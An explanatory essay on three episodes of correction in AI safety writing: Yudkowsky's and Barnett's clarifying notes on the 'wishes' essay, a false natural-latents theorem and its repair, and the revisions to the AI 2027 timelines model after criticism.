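In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of his essay. He wrote that people were misrepresenting the essay as proof that he or MIRI had once thought it would be very difficult to get superintelligent machines "to understand or predict human values". He said this "would obviously be false" and that the essay doesn't argue it. The essay's example is "not about an Artificial Intelligence literally at all", and he would have used an AI if he had been writing about what AI systems can't do. He said the essay's point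 was the algorithmic complexity of human values, which matters within a larger argument because it affects how much people would have to get a superintelligence to want.

He didn't say who had misrepresented him. Barnett's post was an obvious candidate, but it mentions the essay only briefly, and Barnett did not claim that the note was about him.

One commenter on the essay made a complaint closer to the one Yudkowsky was answering, saying that the essay had "not aged well" because language models already granted wishes without misinterpreting them. Yudkowsky replied that the commenter had misunderstood both the essay and the larger argument, and that he would never have expected a superintelligence to be ignorant about people. The commenter accepted the difference between knowing and wanting, but answered that the models also *did* what people asked. Another commenter disputed this, saying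 they had asked ChatGPT week after week for a poem that didn't rhyme, and it kept producing rhymes even after correctly identifying which words rhymed.

The sharpest rejection of the note came in a comment under Barnett's post, more than a year after he published it. The commenter said that Yudkowsky was "implausibly denying that it is an AI parable". They argued that so many literate people could have misread these essays, both when they were new and now, only if the young Yudkowsky was a bad writer who attracted bad readers, which they didn't believe. They preferred to keep reading the essay as a parable about AI and genies, whatever Yudkowsky now said. They labelled this part "Epistemic status: minimal. Mostly feelings."

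### Barnett's clarifications

Barnett had the same trouble with his own readers. His post now opens with a note, marked "ETA" ("edited to add"), in which he says he is not claiming that MIRI thought AI systems wouldn't understand human values. He asks readers who take away only one thing from the post not to make it that claim. He also links to another user's summary, which he largely agrees with.

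Further down, he also warns readers that the topic is confusing and says sceptics should read the thirteen footnotes. Near the end he calls it a strawman to claim that MIRI expected machines to lack any understanding of human values, and adds "I'm not saying this." He admits that his summary of MIRI's position is a caricature, and promises to try to replace it with real quotations if people at MIRI say it is unfair.

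Only the opening addition is labeled as an addition, and it is undated. A participant in the later discussion, who noticed that Barnett had edited the post over time, vouched only for the current version.

About a year after publication, Barnett reviewed the post in a comment. He had not changed his mind about its content, but he agreed with a reader who had called it "important but not well executed". He said he had used careless language, that people had misread him in a predictable direction, and that it had been a mistake to reply to the problem in MIRI's own terms.

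He then restated his main idea. Around 2015, he wrote, many people who theorised about AI safety, particularly on LessWrong, imagined that developers would give a general AI system a specific goal, which it would follow so rigidly that any flaw in the goal could be catastrophic. He thought this worry was misguided, at least for current models, because language models usually follow instructions as the user intended.

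### How to test a clarifying note

Readers can check what either author's post meant without taking his word for it. They can look up the original wording, preferably in a copy the author can't have edited, and see how people understood it before the dispute began and how the author answered them. Then they can ask whether the author is restating something already in the text or adding a claim. An added claim may be true, and the author may have believed it all along, but the old post is not evidence for it.

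The essay's wording supports the main denial in Yudkowsky's note. The Outcome Pump understands nothing, so the story can't be about a machine that tries to understand people and fails. Yudkowsky wrote that a safe genie must share your values, but he never wrote that a genie would be unable to learn them. The essay also makes the point about algorithmic complexity, though only in one short paragraph near the end of a long and vivid story. Readers can check much of this, because the passage Barnett quoted is still in the essay word for word, and a copy of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* on another site opens without the note.

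Yudkowsky's remark that the example isn't literally about AI is true but proves little, since a parable about AI doesn't need an AI in it. One commenter under the essay assumed that the lessons about genies "are supposed to be applied to artificial intelligences". Yudkowsky encouraged this reading in the original discussion, when a reader named Eric suggested that people would refine a device like the Outcome Pump until it was safe. Yudkowsky answered that a powerful enough pump could wish for more powerful ones, until trial and error could no longer control it. This is his familiar worry about AI systems that improve themselves, and Eric found the same concern on the website of the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called.

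Later readers had even more reason to connect the story with AI. Rational Animations' *The hidden complexity of wishes* (2023), released eight days before Barnett's post, is an animated version that uses the story to explain why it is hard to specify human values to a powerful system. Yudkowsky approved its changes to the text. Rational Animations introduced the video as the start of a series on "outer alignment", a common name for the problem of giving an AI system the right goal.

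But the commenter who rejected the note overcorrected. Yudkowsky says in the same note that the essay bears on what a superintelligence would have to want, so he wasn't denying that it is relevant to AI.

The added claim is about the larger argument, which the essay doesn't contain. In the discussion below the essay, one participant tried to write that argument out: people don't know how to steer the process that gives an AI system its values, and that process is very unlikely to produce a long, specific set of values by luck. GPT-4's knowledge of human values doesn't weaken this argument.

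Another participant objected that complexity hardly matters to an argument of that form. If it takes N bits to write down a set of values, the chance of hitting it at random is one in 2^N, which is below one in a million at 20 bits. An unsteered system would therefore miss simple values too. The objector allowed that complexity could matter if people had enough control to hit a simple target but not a complicated one. Yudkowsky could defend his note on that basis, but he would have to argue for it separately.

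Yudkowsky also leaves the strongest criticism unanswered in the note, because he denies only a claim about superintelligences. GPT-4 is not a superintelligence, and it could judge outcomes in plain language though it was far from dangerous enough to take over. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not predict such good language ability so early, and that this is "an update to some of our models of AI". The commenter who called the note implausible pointed out that in 2007 people knew a superintelligence could describe human values, but expected it to be too late to ask by the time one existed. In another discussion that Barnett started, Paul Christiano was somewhat frustrated that Yudkowsky hadn't really acknowledged how different 2023 looked from the picture in his writing.

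The current text of Barnett's post supports the note he added at the top. In the body, he grants that MIRI never thought the difficulty was getting a machine to understand human values, and his argument depends on the difference between understanding values and being able to state them openly. But he has edited the post, so readers can't tell from the page whether it was this clear in October 2023. His early critics may have misread it carelessly, or an earlier wording may have made their misreadings reasonable. Barnett accepts part of the blame in his review, which Yudkowsky doesn't do in his note.

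The restatement fails the last part of the test, as Barnett partly admits when he says it is "not identical" to the post. The post was about three named people and a function that scores outcomes, while the restatement is about a common belief on a website and machines that take instructions too literally. The two overlap, since Barnett also used GPT-4's obedience as evidence in the post. But the new claim is easier to defend with examples from chatbots, and a reader can accept it without accepting that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger should change their minds.

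It is also harder to check, because he quotes nobody who held the belief. The best evidence comes from the other discussion, where Barnett had complained that people were forgetting what they used to think the alignment problem was. Rohin Shah replied that when he joined the field in late 2017, he thought the problem was to construct a utility function for an AI system to optimise, which was "clearly wrong" in hindsight. He had come to think that LessWrong was far too attached to that framing. But Christiano pointed to years of his own writing in which he had expected AI systems to predict human approval well before they were catastrophically dangerous, and he thought other researchers had broadly similar views. Barnett conceded that he had described alignment researchers "with a fairly broad brush". His original comment now has two more additions marked "ETA", both saying that he doesn't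 mean everyone.

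## A 2025 theorem about natural latents that readers found to be false

Barnett and Yudkowsky never settled their dispute because it was about what an old essay meant, and calculation could not resolve that. John Wentworth, who had reviewed Turner's power-seeking post, and his collaborator David Lorell faced a simpler kind of criticism in October 2025, when two readers posted a numerical counterexample to a theorem the pair had published in August. Wentworth and Lorell checked the numbers, agreed, and had a replacement about two weeks later. They took much longer to put a warning on another theorem that depended on the false one.

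### Natural latents

A latent variable is a quantity that people don't observe directly but use to explain what they do observe. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents that make the same predictions about the world but explain them with different latent variables. They ask when one agent can be sure that its latents are a function of the other's. If the agents are a person and an AI system, the answer bears on whether people could translate the system's concepts into their own.

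In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, somebody rolls a die of unknown bias 1,000 times. Call the first 500 rolls X1, the last 500 X2 and the bias Λ. The bias roughly meets two conditions. Mediation means that X1 and X2 are independent once you know Λ, so the early rolls no longer help you predict the late ones. Redundancy means that you can learn about as much about Λ from either X1 or X2 alone as from all 1,000 rolls. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions a natural latent.

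### What "approximately" means

Real data almost never meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell need a number for how far off they are. They used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the cost of using a distribution Q in place of the true distribution P:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

The sum runs over every possible outcome x, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. If P is a fair coin and Q is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.51. With the coins swapped it is 0.37, so the order matters. The divergence has no upper limit, because Q can give an outcome a chance as close to zero as you like.

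The error on a redundancy condition is the divergence between the real distribution and one that meets the condition exactly. The comparison distribution keeps the real probabilities of X1 and X2 but lets Λ depend only on X2. If the divergence is at most ε, X2 alone gives all the information the data contain about Λ, to within ε. A second error measures the same thing for X1.

Building on such approximations requires a limit on how much the errors grow. A useful theorem therefore assumes errors of at most ε and guarantees a result whose error is at most a fixed multiple of ε, whatever the distribution.

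### The claim and its proof

On 21 August 2025, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (johnswentworth and Lorell, 2025) offered a guarantee of this kind. Resampling a latent means replacing its value with a new one, Λ′, drawn using only part of the data. In the die example, someone who has seen only the last 500 rolls, X2, works out how likely each bias is, then picks one at random with those probabilities. Because the draw uses only X2, X1 gives no further information about Λ′ once you know X2, so one of the two redundancy conditions holds exactly.

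According to the theorem, if both redundancy errors of the original latent are at most ε, and every combination of values has some chance of occurring, then the remaining redundancy error of Λ′ is at most 9ε. The authors called this claim intuitive but "surprisingly tricky to prove".

Their proof had three steps. They began by shrinking the errors. If you replace Λ with a blank 999 times out of 1,000, all the errors fall to a thousandth of their former size. A counterexample with large errors would therefore imply one with tiny errors, and the authors concluded that they had to prove the theorem only for tiny errors. They then used a standard approximation for distributions that are very close together:

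KL(P‖Q) ≈ 2 × Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))²

This turns the divergence into an ordinary squared distance between points whose coordinates are the square roots of the probabilities. Finally, they connected the two distributions they wanted to compare by a path of three segments, each at most √(ε/2) long. The whole path is at most 3√(ε/2) long, and squaring and doubling that gives a bound of 9ε.

They also ran a numerical search for the worst case. It suggested a limit of about 8ε, and they expected to be able to prove something nearer 4ε.

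### The step that failed

Jeremy Gillen, another researcher, commented first on the post. He wrote that the shrinking step "feels like magic" and that he was "kinda suspicious of it", though the rest made sense to him. Wentworth agreed that it felt like a powerful technique and explained how he had come up with it.

By mid-October Gillen and Alfred Harwood had been working through the post for a project at the research group Dovetail, and they reported a mistake. The approximation in the second step needs the ratio of P to Q to be close to 1 for each outcome. Shrinking reduces the probabilities of the non-blank outcomes under P and Q by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change.

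If P gives two outcomes equal chances and Q gives one of them a chance of one in a million, the divergence is 6.21, but the approximation gives 1.17. If the latent is blank 999 times out of 1,000, the figures fall to 0.00621 and 0.00117. Both are now tiny, but the approximation is still too low by a factor of more than five.

The authors at first thought the flaw might not be fatal, because the terms that the approximation leaves out go to zero. But the other terms in the sum go to zero at the same rate, so the omitted terms remain the same fraction of the total. After looking at the code Gillen and Harwood supplied, the authors acknowledged the problem and thanked them.

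### The counterexample

Besides the gap in the proof, Gillen and Harwood found a distribution in which the new error was more than ten times the larger of the old ones, so the theorem itself was false. They found the distribution first, and it led them to the mistake in the proof.

Wentworth and Lorell had earlier found similar numerical counterexamples, with nearly all the probability on one outcome, and blamed rounding errors in the software. Gillen was at first also "totally convinced" that rounding errors were the cause, and spent a full day looking for the bug. He and Harwood confirmed the result only after switching to a tool that calculates with much higher precision.

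The table gives a milder example of the same kind. X1, X2 and Λ can each be 0 or 1, and each entry is the number of times that combination occurs in ten trillion draws.

| X1 | X2 | Λ = 0 | Λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | nearly 5 trillion | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 trillion | 2.5 trillion |
| 0 | 1 | 300 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When X2 is 1, X1 is nearly always 1 too, and Λ is then 1 half the time. Someone who sees only X2 = 1 will therefore draw Λ′ = 1 half the time. But in the roughly 310 draws where X1 is 0, Λ was 1 only ten times, and the resampled Λ′ is 1 about 155 times.

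These draws add a lot to the error because Λ = 1 is almost impossible given X1 = 0 alone, and KL divergence heavily penalizes a stand-in distribution that gives almost no probability to an outcome that happens. In units of 10⁻¹¹, the two original errors are about 2.0 and 2.3, and the new error is about 36.8. That is nearly 16 times the larger original error, while the theorem allowed at most nine times.

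The theorem would still be false with a larger number in place of the 9. Wentworth and Lorell worked out what happens in Gillen and Harwood's example as the odd draws become rarer. If Λ is 0 r times as often as it is 1 in those draws (r is 30 in the table), the new error approaches 5(r + 1)/11 times the sum of the old errors. Since r can be as large as you like, the new error can exceed any fixed multiple of that sum.

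The breakdown is slow, however. The authors tried r = 20 million with probabilities around one in 10⁹⁰, and the ratio was about 137. Someone using the theorem in practice might never meet a distribution that breaks the bound badly, but the authors had claimed that the bound held for every distribution with no zero probabilities.

### A different measure of error

In the thread under Gillen's comment, Wentworth and Lorell kept a running log of their attempts to repair the theorem. One early idea was to judge latents only by their predictions about observable data, but Gillen pointed out that this made the redundancy conditions trivial, and they agreed. They then proposed a general rule for adding up errors, but Lorell soon found numerical counterexamples to its broadest form.

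They did prove a narrower version, with help from a language model. If you force the distribution to meet one redundancy condition and then the other, the KL divergence from the original distribution to the final one is at most the sum of the two original errors. In the table's units, that divergence is about 3.5 and the limit is 4.3. The true theorem concerns the divergence from the original distribution, which contains only ten of the draws that each add a lot to the divergence, while the false one concerned the divergence from the resampled distribution, which contains 155.

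On 31 October Lorell published a fuller replacement, which used the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence. To calculate it, you average the two distributions and measure how far each is from the average:

JS(P‖Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

In *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence*, Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2026) call the divergence a standard tool in statistics, information theory and machine learning. It is the same in both directions and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. M, the average of P and Q, gives every outcome at least half the probability that P does, so an outcome that Q nearly rules out can't make the divergence arbitrarily large.

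Lorell's theorem covers mediation as well as redundancy. Let ε1 and ε2 be the original latent's redundancy errors for X1 and X2, and εm its mediation error, all in JS divergence. If you resample the latent from X1, then

- the redundancy error for X1 is zero,
- the redundancy error for X2 is at most (2√ε1 + √ε2)², and
- the mediation error is at most (2√ε1 + √εm)².

If all three original errors equal ε, the last two limits are both 9ε, the same multiple as in the false theorem, because Lorell kept the idea of a path with several legs. The square root of the JS divergence is a true distance, so a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. He could therefore add up legs of any size without shrinking anything first. With the table's distribution and resampling from X2, the new JS error is about 2.3 times the larger of the old ones.

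The replacement proves a similar claim about a different measure, JS divergence, and the original claim remains false for KL divergence. Lorell acknowledged that the change of measure might matter. He wrote that JS divergence looked somewhat ad hoc next to KL, and that he and Wentworth weren't sure whether to switch the rest of their theory to it. One commenter argued that KL divergence is asymmetric because it measures the loss from modelling a true distribution with a false one, so anyone who wishes it were symmetric is probably using the wrong tool.

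### The theorem built on the false one

By the time Gillen and Harwood reported the error, Wentworth and Lorell had already used the theorem in another post, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". They published it on 22 August, the day after the theorem. It had 126 karma in one listing, compared with 68 for the resampling post.

A stochastic natural latent meets the mediation and redundancy conditions but may contain random noise. A deterministic one is almost fully determined by either X1 or X2 alone. For example, 500 flips of a coin with unknown bias won't give you its exact bias, but they will usually tell you whether it favours heads. The proposed theorem was that if an approximate stochastic latent exists, so does an approximate deterministic one, with errors at most nine times as large. The attempted proof used resampling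 to make one condition hold exactly, then merged the latent's values until it was a function of the data.

They had spent most of four months on the problem and offered a $500 bounty for a proof. They closed the bounty and added a dated edit to *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*, a post about a related question, saying that the earlier prize had been claimed "(By us.)". They expected nearly all their later work on natural latents to build on the result.

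The counterexample invalidated one step of this proof but did not show that its conclusion was false. In the first days Wentworth and Lorell were more than 80% confident that they had a "fundamental and fatal flaw for a pretty big chunk of our theory". Gillen was more hopeful and expected somebody to rescue the result. He had spent much of a week looking for a counterexample to the bigger theorem, partly by hand, and in every case he tried, the deterministic latent's error was within a factor of two of the stochastic one's.

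Gillen was right, though the repair took until August 2026. Lorell spent about a month working with language models on a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The new theorem bounds the sum of the deterministic latent's errors by 1,771 times the sum of the errors of any stochastic latent. The authors had once thought they had proved a constant of 9. Lorell said the proof was not fit to print in prose. A commenter who had independently written the same conjecture in Lean used Lorell's files to prove that version too, which made it less likely that the models had proved a subtly different statement.

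Other people then improved the result in the comments and the public code, and the constant soon fell to 96. Lorell had guessed from his tests that the true value was about 1.838, but another commenter argued that it must be at least 1.948.

### Why the error was easy to settle

Gillen and Harwood's criticism worked quickly because both sides agreed on what would prove the theorem false. The authors had claimed that an inequality held for every distribution of a certain kind, so one counterexample was enough. Nobody had to decide what the authors had meant, how confident they had sounded or what a typical reader would have taken from the post.

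Critics of Redwood Research's post had no such test. The post was misleading mainly because of its order and emphasis, and no number could show exactly how much less enthusiastic it should have been. In the dispute over *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, the two sides couldn't even agree on which claim to test.

A false theorem is also easier to mark, because a note with a counterexample applies to one statement, needs no judgement about tone, and won't become too harsh or too lenient as opinions change. But someone has to check the theorem first. Turner's 91% figure could also have been checked by calculation, and it stayed in his post for years without a comment.

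The counterexample also left open what the mistake meant for the rest of the theory. Wentworth and Lorell had to judge whether to look for another proof, change the measure of error or abandon part of the programme, and they and Gillen initially disagreed about this.

### Late and uneven notices

The error was easy to mark, but a June 2026 copy of *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* on GreaterWrong, a site that mirrors LessWrong, has no notice of it. Eight months after the authors had accepted the counterexample, the text still included the promise to "prove that claim", and readers learned that the theorem was false only if they reached the comments. The title is still true in a sense, since Lorell's replacement shows that resampling does conserve redundancy approximately, but the 9ε bound and the proof below it are wrong.

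A mirror copy of the bigger theorem's post from 29 June 2026 had no notice either. By 16 August the post had a notice at the top, saying that a step "turned out to be invalid and we couldn't repair it" and linking to the new proof. Lorell had announced that proof on 11 August, so the authors seem to have marked the failure only when they could also announce the repair. For most of a year, anyone who read only the post would have thought the question was settled.

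They did better with the post that introduces *Natural Latents*. In its opening section they had written that the recent proof allowed them to rewrite an older paper "without sacrificing generality". Right after that sentence they inserted an update that begins "Nope, that proof turned out to have a fatal flaw" and ends by calling the problem open again. Readers can't easily miss the correction there. Readers can also see how much is affected, because the paper's main theorems have their own proofs and the authors had cited the failed result only to justify working with deterministic latents. But the update is undated, and its last clause went out of date when Lorell announced the new proof.

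## How the AI 2027 authors revised their timelines model after criticism

Critics of the scenario *AI 2027* challenged the calculation behind its forecast date. They could not refute the forecast with a counterexample, as Gillen and Harwood had refuted a theorem, because the date was still ahead. The authors responded with a comment, marked edits, a long reply and eventually a new model, and they have since moved their dates both later and earlier. The scenario, which is much better known than the model, keeps its original story and title.

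### The forecast behind the story

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, had recommended against his own 2019 post in the annual review. He had also written a scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, and promised a sequel, but according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he could say little in public while he worked at OpenAI. He left in 2024 and founded the group to write the sequel. One of his co-authors, Eli Lifland, ranks first in a forecasting programme at the RAND think tank.

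The AI 2027 site tells a story that forks partway through, as Filan described it in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), and links to appendices with numerical forecasts. In March 2027 of the story, a fictional company has a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at the leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

*Timelines Forecast* (2025), an AI 2027 appendix by Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, estimates when a superhuman coder will arrive. They also posted it on the Alignment Forum as *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*. They use two methods. The first extends a trend in the length of tasks that AI systems can do. The second starts from a forecast of when AI systems will reach the top score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and adds the time needed to get from there to real work at an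 AI company. Most of the criticism was about the first method.

The trend comes from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability (80% in this forecast), measured by how long skilled people need for them. METR had found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that. The forecast started from a horizon of 15 minutes.

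With Lifland's settings, the first method gave a median of August 2027 and the second a median of December 2028. His own median, after allowing for factors the models left out, was 2030, and Kokotajlo's was 2028. So the story's date was earlier than either author's median when they published it. They had set the story in 2027 because they thought it was the most likely single year. The most likely year can come well before the median when a forecast has a long tail of later dates, and the tail of Lifland's forecast extended past 2050.

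### How the curve reaches infinity

The authors gave 45% of the weight to an exponential trend, in which every doubling takes as long as the last, and 45% to a superexponential trend, in which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. They gave the remaining 10% to a trend in which doublings get slower.

Suppose that the first doubling takes five months. In the superexponential case the second takes 4.5 months, the third 4.05, and so on, so the total is

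5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) months.

If the first doubling takes 5 months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, the total is 5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) months. If S is the sum in brackets, multiplying it by 0.9 removes the leading 1, so 0.9 × S = S − 1 and S = 10. Infinitely many doublings would therefore take 50 months in total.

Ten doublings take about 33 months and raise the horizon from 15 minutes to 256 hours, or about six working weeks. Twenty take about 44 months and raise it to more than a century of full-time work. Infinitely many more fit into the last six of the 50 months. In the exponential case, the horizon after 50 months is only 256 hours.

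The authors measured progress in months at the pace of 2024, not in calendar months. They assumed that AI systems speed up research as they improve, so later months of progress take less calendar time. Even the "exponential" case therefore bends upwards when plotted against calendar time.

### What titotal objected to

On 19 June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a long assessment of this model, on Substack and the Effective Altruism Forum. In it, titotal thanked Lifland for checking the text for errors. Lifland disagreed with titotal about method but had already promised several changes to the write-up.

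The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* quotes titotal's objections and answers them one by one. The broadest objection was that nobody should base decisions on a model with neither a strong theory behind it nor a good record of fitting past data. Titotal also showed that many different curves fit METR's few data points and give very different forecasts.

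Other objections were about the arithmetic. The sum above does not include the starting horizon, so the superexponential curve reaches infinity on the same date whether AI systems begin with 15-minute tasks or with meaninglessly short ones. The model also matched past events poorly when run backwards. The curve in the authors' best-known graph did not come from the model.

Titotal thought the forecast as a whole looked more rigorous than it was, because a casual reader would see the data, graphs and appendices and assume that the dates came from well-founded extrapolation. Titotal offered no rival forecast, saying that precise yearly dates would only "cement overconfidence".

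The authors posted an updated model on the site on 8 June, after titotal had written most of the critique. It addressed some of the objections but not most of them. Lifland apologised for not announcing the update.

The AI Futures Project kept the old results in its summary table, which lists the April and May versions of Lifland's forecasts in adjacent rows. The first method's median moved from 2027 to 2029, and the second's from 2028 to 2030. In another cell, the authors note that they edited one figure four days after publication. Readers can compare these versions much more easily than the two versions of Turner's post.

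### A first answer in the comments

Lifland first replied in a LessWrong comment on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo. He accepted several mistakes and awarded titotal $500 under a scheme that paid people for finding errors, but wrote that the critique was not strong enough to move their overall median significantly. He later added, in brackets after that sentence, that he now thought it plausible that the resulting changes would do so. The edit has no date, but he left the original claim in place, so readers can see that he changed his mind.

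He also discussed whether to add a disclaimer. The forecast lacked a prominent statement that it relied on many uncertain choices as well as trends, and he agreed that people could get the wrong impression. But he worried that a warning would make readers outside the forum dismiss a forecast he considered informative, and added that this might be motivated reasoning.

One commenter said the technical details now looked like free parameters that the authors had adjusted until the results matched their intuitions. Lifland replied that he had tried not to do this but had probably done it to some extent, and he agreed that the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast. Another commenter defended the exercise as a check that the authors' general picture didn't contradict known trends.

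### The error in the code

The authors published their full reply in December 2025, about six months after the critique. They agreed that their original model had "important limitations and a few outright errors". The most important was a bug that titotal's backward test had exposed.

The model uses an estimate of how much AI systems are speeding up research at each point. Lifland's median settings were 1.1 times the normal speed at the start and 8.5 times once a superhuman coder exists. The code filled in the values between with a geometric average, which gave √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.06, at the halfway point. Lifland had meant to average only the extra speed, the part above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.87. The published model therefore had research running more than 60% too fast at the halfway point.

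The faulty formula also gave multipliers below 1 for past years, which would mean early AI systems had slowed research. Fixing it moved the median for a superhuman coder back by nine months. Lifland took responsibility for the bug. He said his write-up hadn't been precise enough to prove what he had intended, and that the best evidence of his intent was the original code, which stored each multiplier with 1 already subtracted.

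The fix also made the superexponential curve fit past time horizons much better, but it made the exponential curve fit them worse. The authors called the improvement luck, since they hadn't run the test before publishing. They wrote that they would have found the bug if they had.

Together, the corrections moved the first method's median, with Lifland's settings, from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. They include changes prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, who also received $500, and a few that the authors thought of themselves. Much of the shift came before titotal's critique was public, since the May version already had a median of 2029. But titotal had also written to the authors about errors, so outsiders can't divide the credit exactly.

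The authors described changes of this size as normal in a young field. They said another model, which had inspired many of their own choices, had an error, and that correcting it moved that model's median from about 2040 to about 2030.

### What the authors refused to change

The authors dropped one weak argument for superexponential growth and admitted that their thinking had been underdeveloped. But they disagreed that they had given it too much weight, and now thought the 45% they had assigned it was too low.

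Their main argument relies on the way METR measures tasks. If an AI system is better than people at tasks of every length, there is no length at which it starts to fail, so its time horizon is infinite. If such a system takes a finite amount of computing power and research, the time horizon curve must reach infinity at some finite point, which an exponential curve never does. Their second argument is that very long tasks mostly need the same skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so once a system has them, each further doubling of the time horizon should be easier.

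The first argument depends on measuring a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it. Someone who measures difficulty by the number of steps could reasonably expect that there will always be harder tasks, and so no infinite horizon. The authors acknowledged this and said they knew of no precise version of the step-based measure.

Even if both arguments are right, they show only that the curve bends eventually. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland guessed from his own coding experience that substantial acceleration would start at horizons of weeks to months, whereas the formula starts accelerating at 15 minutes. When he estimated the difficulty of successive doublings without looking at what his answers implied, they suggested that the formula was too aggressive at short horizons. He tried other formulas, found none that was as simple and fitted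 better, and kept this one for the next model, with a median shrinkage of 8% per doubling instead of 10%. With that change alone, the doublings take 12.5 times as long in total as the first one, so if the first takes five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 62.5 months, about a year later than with 10%.

This choice had a large effect on the forecast. In his first comment, Lifland estimated that someone who ruled out built-in superexponential growth but accepted everything else would still put the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 at more than 10%. His updated models put it at about 25–40%.

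He also answered the objection about the starting horizon. If AI systems could do only much shorter tasks today, he said, the model should also assume slower doubling, because doubling speed depends on ability, not on the date. In the example above, a curve that starts six doublings lower, at about 14 seconds, should have a first doubling of 9.4 months and would reach infinity after 94 months. This is consistent, but it means that correcting the model's starting horizon also requires changing the first doubling time.

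The authors said the recent data were not strong evidence for either the slower or the faster trend. In a footnote, they estimated the doubling time by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 15 minutes, with GPT-5, which came out on 7 August 2025 with a horizon of 26 minutes. Counting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release, they got about seven months, in line with the slower trend. Counting from 1 April, when they published, they got about four months, in line with the faster one. The second figure is wrong because they put the gap between 1 April and 7 August at 3.2 months, when it is about 4.2. The correct result is a little over five months, between the two trends.

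The two sides disagreed more about whether to base decisions on such a model. Lifland argued that people can't avoid betting on when advanced AI will arrive, since even someone who refuses to name a year makes such a bet when deciding whether to start law school. He would rather adjust a flawed model than rely on intuition alone. This doesn't answer titotal's worry that a precise-looking model makes people more confident than they should be.

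### The graph and the small print

Titotal called the best-known graph false because its curve looked like the model's output but wasn't. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander had cited new AI systems that landed near the curve as evidence for their forecast, though Kokotajlo said it was "way too early to call".

The authors agreed that they should have plotted a result from the model or said clearly that they hadn't. Lifland had meant to replace the curve but ran out of time before the deadline. They then found that the curve didn't follow their own description, in which each doubling takes 15% less time than the last. A second bug had made growth in 2025 steeper than described. They apologised and put a revised graph on the site, labelled as edited, that keeps the original curve and adds real results from the model.

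They still thought titotal was making too much of the mistake. In 2025 the drawn curve ran above the model's typical results, so a new system that landed on the curve had done better than the model typically predicted, and they had understated their case. That argument holds for the speed of progress, but as they wrote, the new result is mostly evidence that doublings were fast and only weak evidence about whether doublings were getting faster.

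The other edits are in the forecast itself, where the authors say they have marked every significant change since the critique. They labelled the exponential case as exponential only before AI speeds up research. They explained that their RE-Bench dates are based on personal judgement as well as a fitted curve. They also added a disclaimer, which Lifland had hesitated over, that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" and is highly uncertain.

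Titotal also had to retract a claim, made in the original critique, that the write-up left out one of the model's inputs. The authors had pointed to where the write-up included it.

Notes like these also go out of date. A note at the top of an October 2025 copy of the forecast says the updates lengthen Lifland's timelines "noticeably but not greatly". In November, his median date for AGI was four years later than it had been in April.

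### A new model and more dates

On 31 December 2025, *AI Futures Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) replaced the old forecast with a single model of both the arrival of advanced AI and what follows. The new model put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one had, largely because the authors now expected AI systems to speed up research less before that point. It starts in 2012, so readers can check how well it matches the past, and they can change its settings on a website. It no longer includes RE-Bench, which titotal had considered pointless in the old model, a criticism the authors had basically accepted.

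After several news articles misreported the change, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* on 27 January 2026. The post lists their past forecasts by date, mostly with links to the original statements. The table shows their median forecasts for AGI, which they define as AI that can match or beat the best human experts at nearly every kind of mental work.

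| When stated | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | – | 2033 |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland said he moved his forecast to 2033 partly because of corrections to the old model, and to 2035 because of early results from the new one. Readers can therefore see roughly how much the criticism affected his forecasts. Kokotajlo's entries are mostly quotations from the time. Those for late 2025 mention slower progress and a conversation with another researcher, but not the bug.

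The next revision, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published on 2 April 2026, instead moved the dates earlier, because METR had measured faster growth in time horizons and new systems had kept up the pace. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AGI moved about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder needs from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him.

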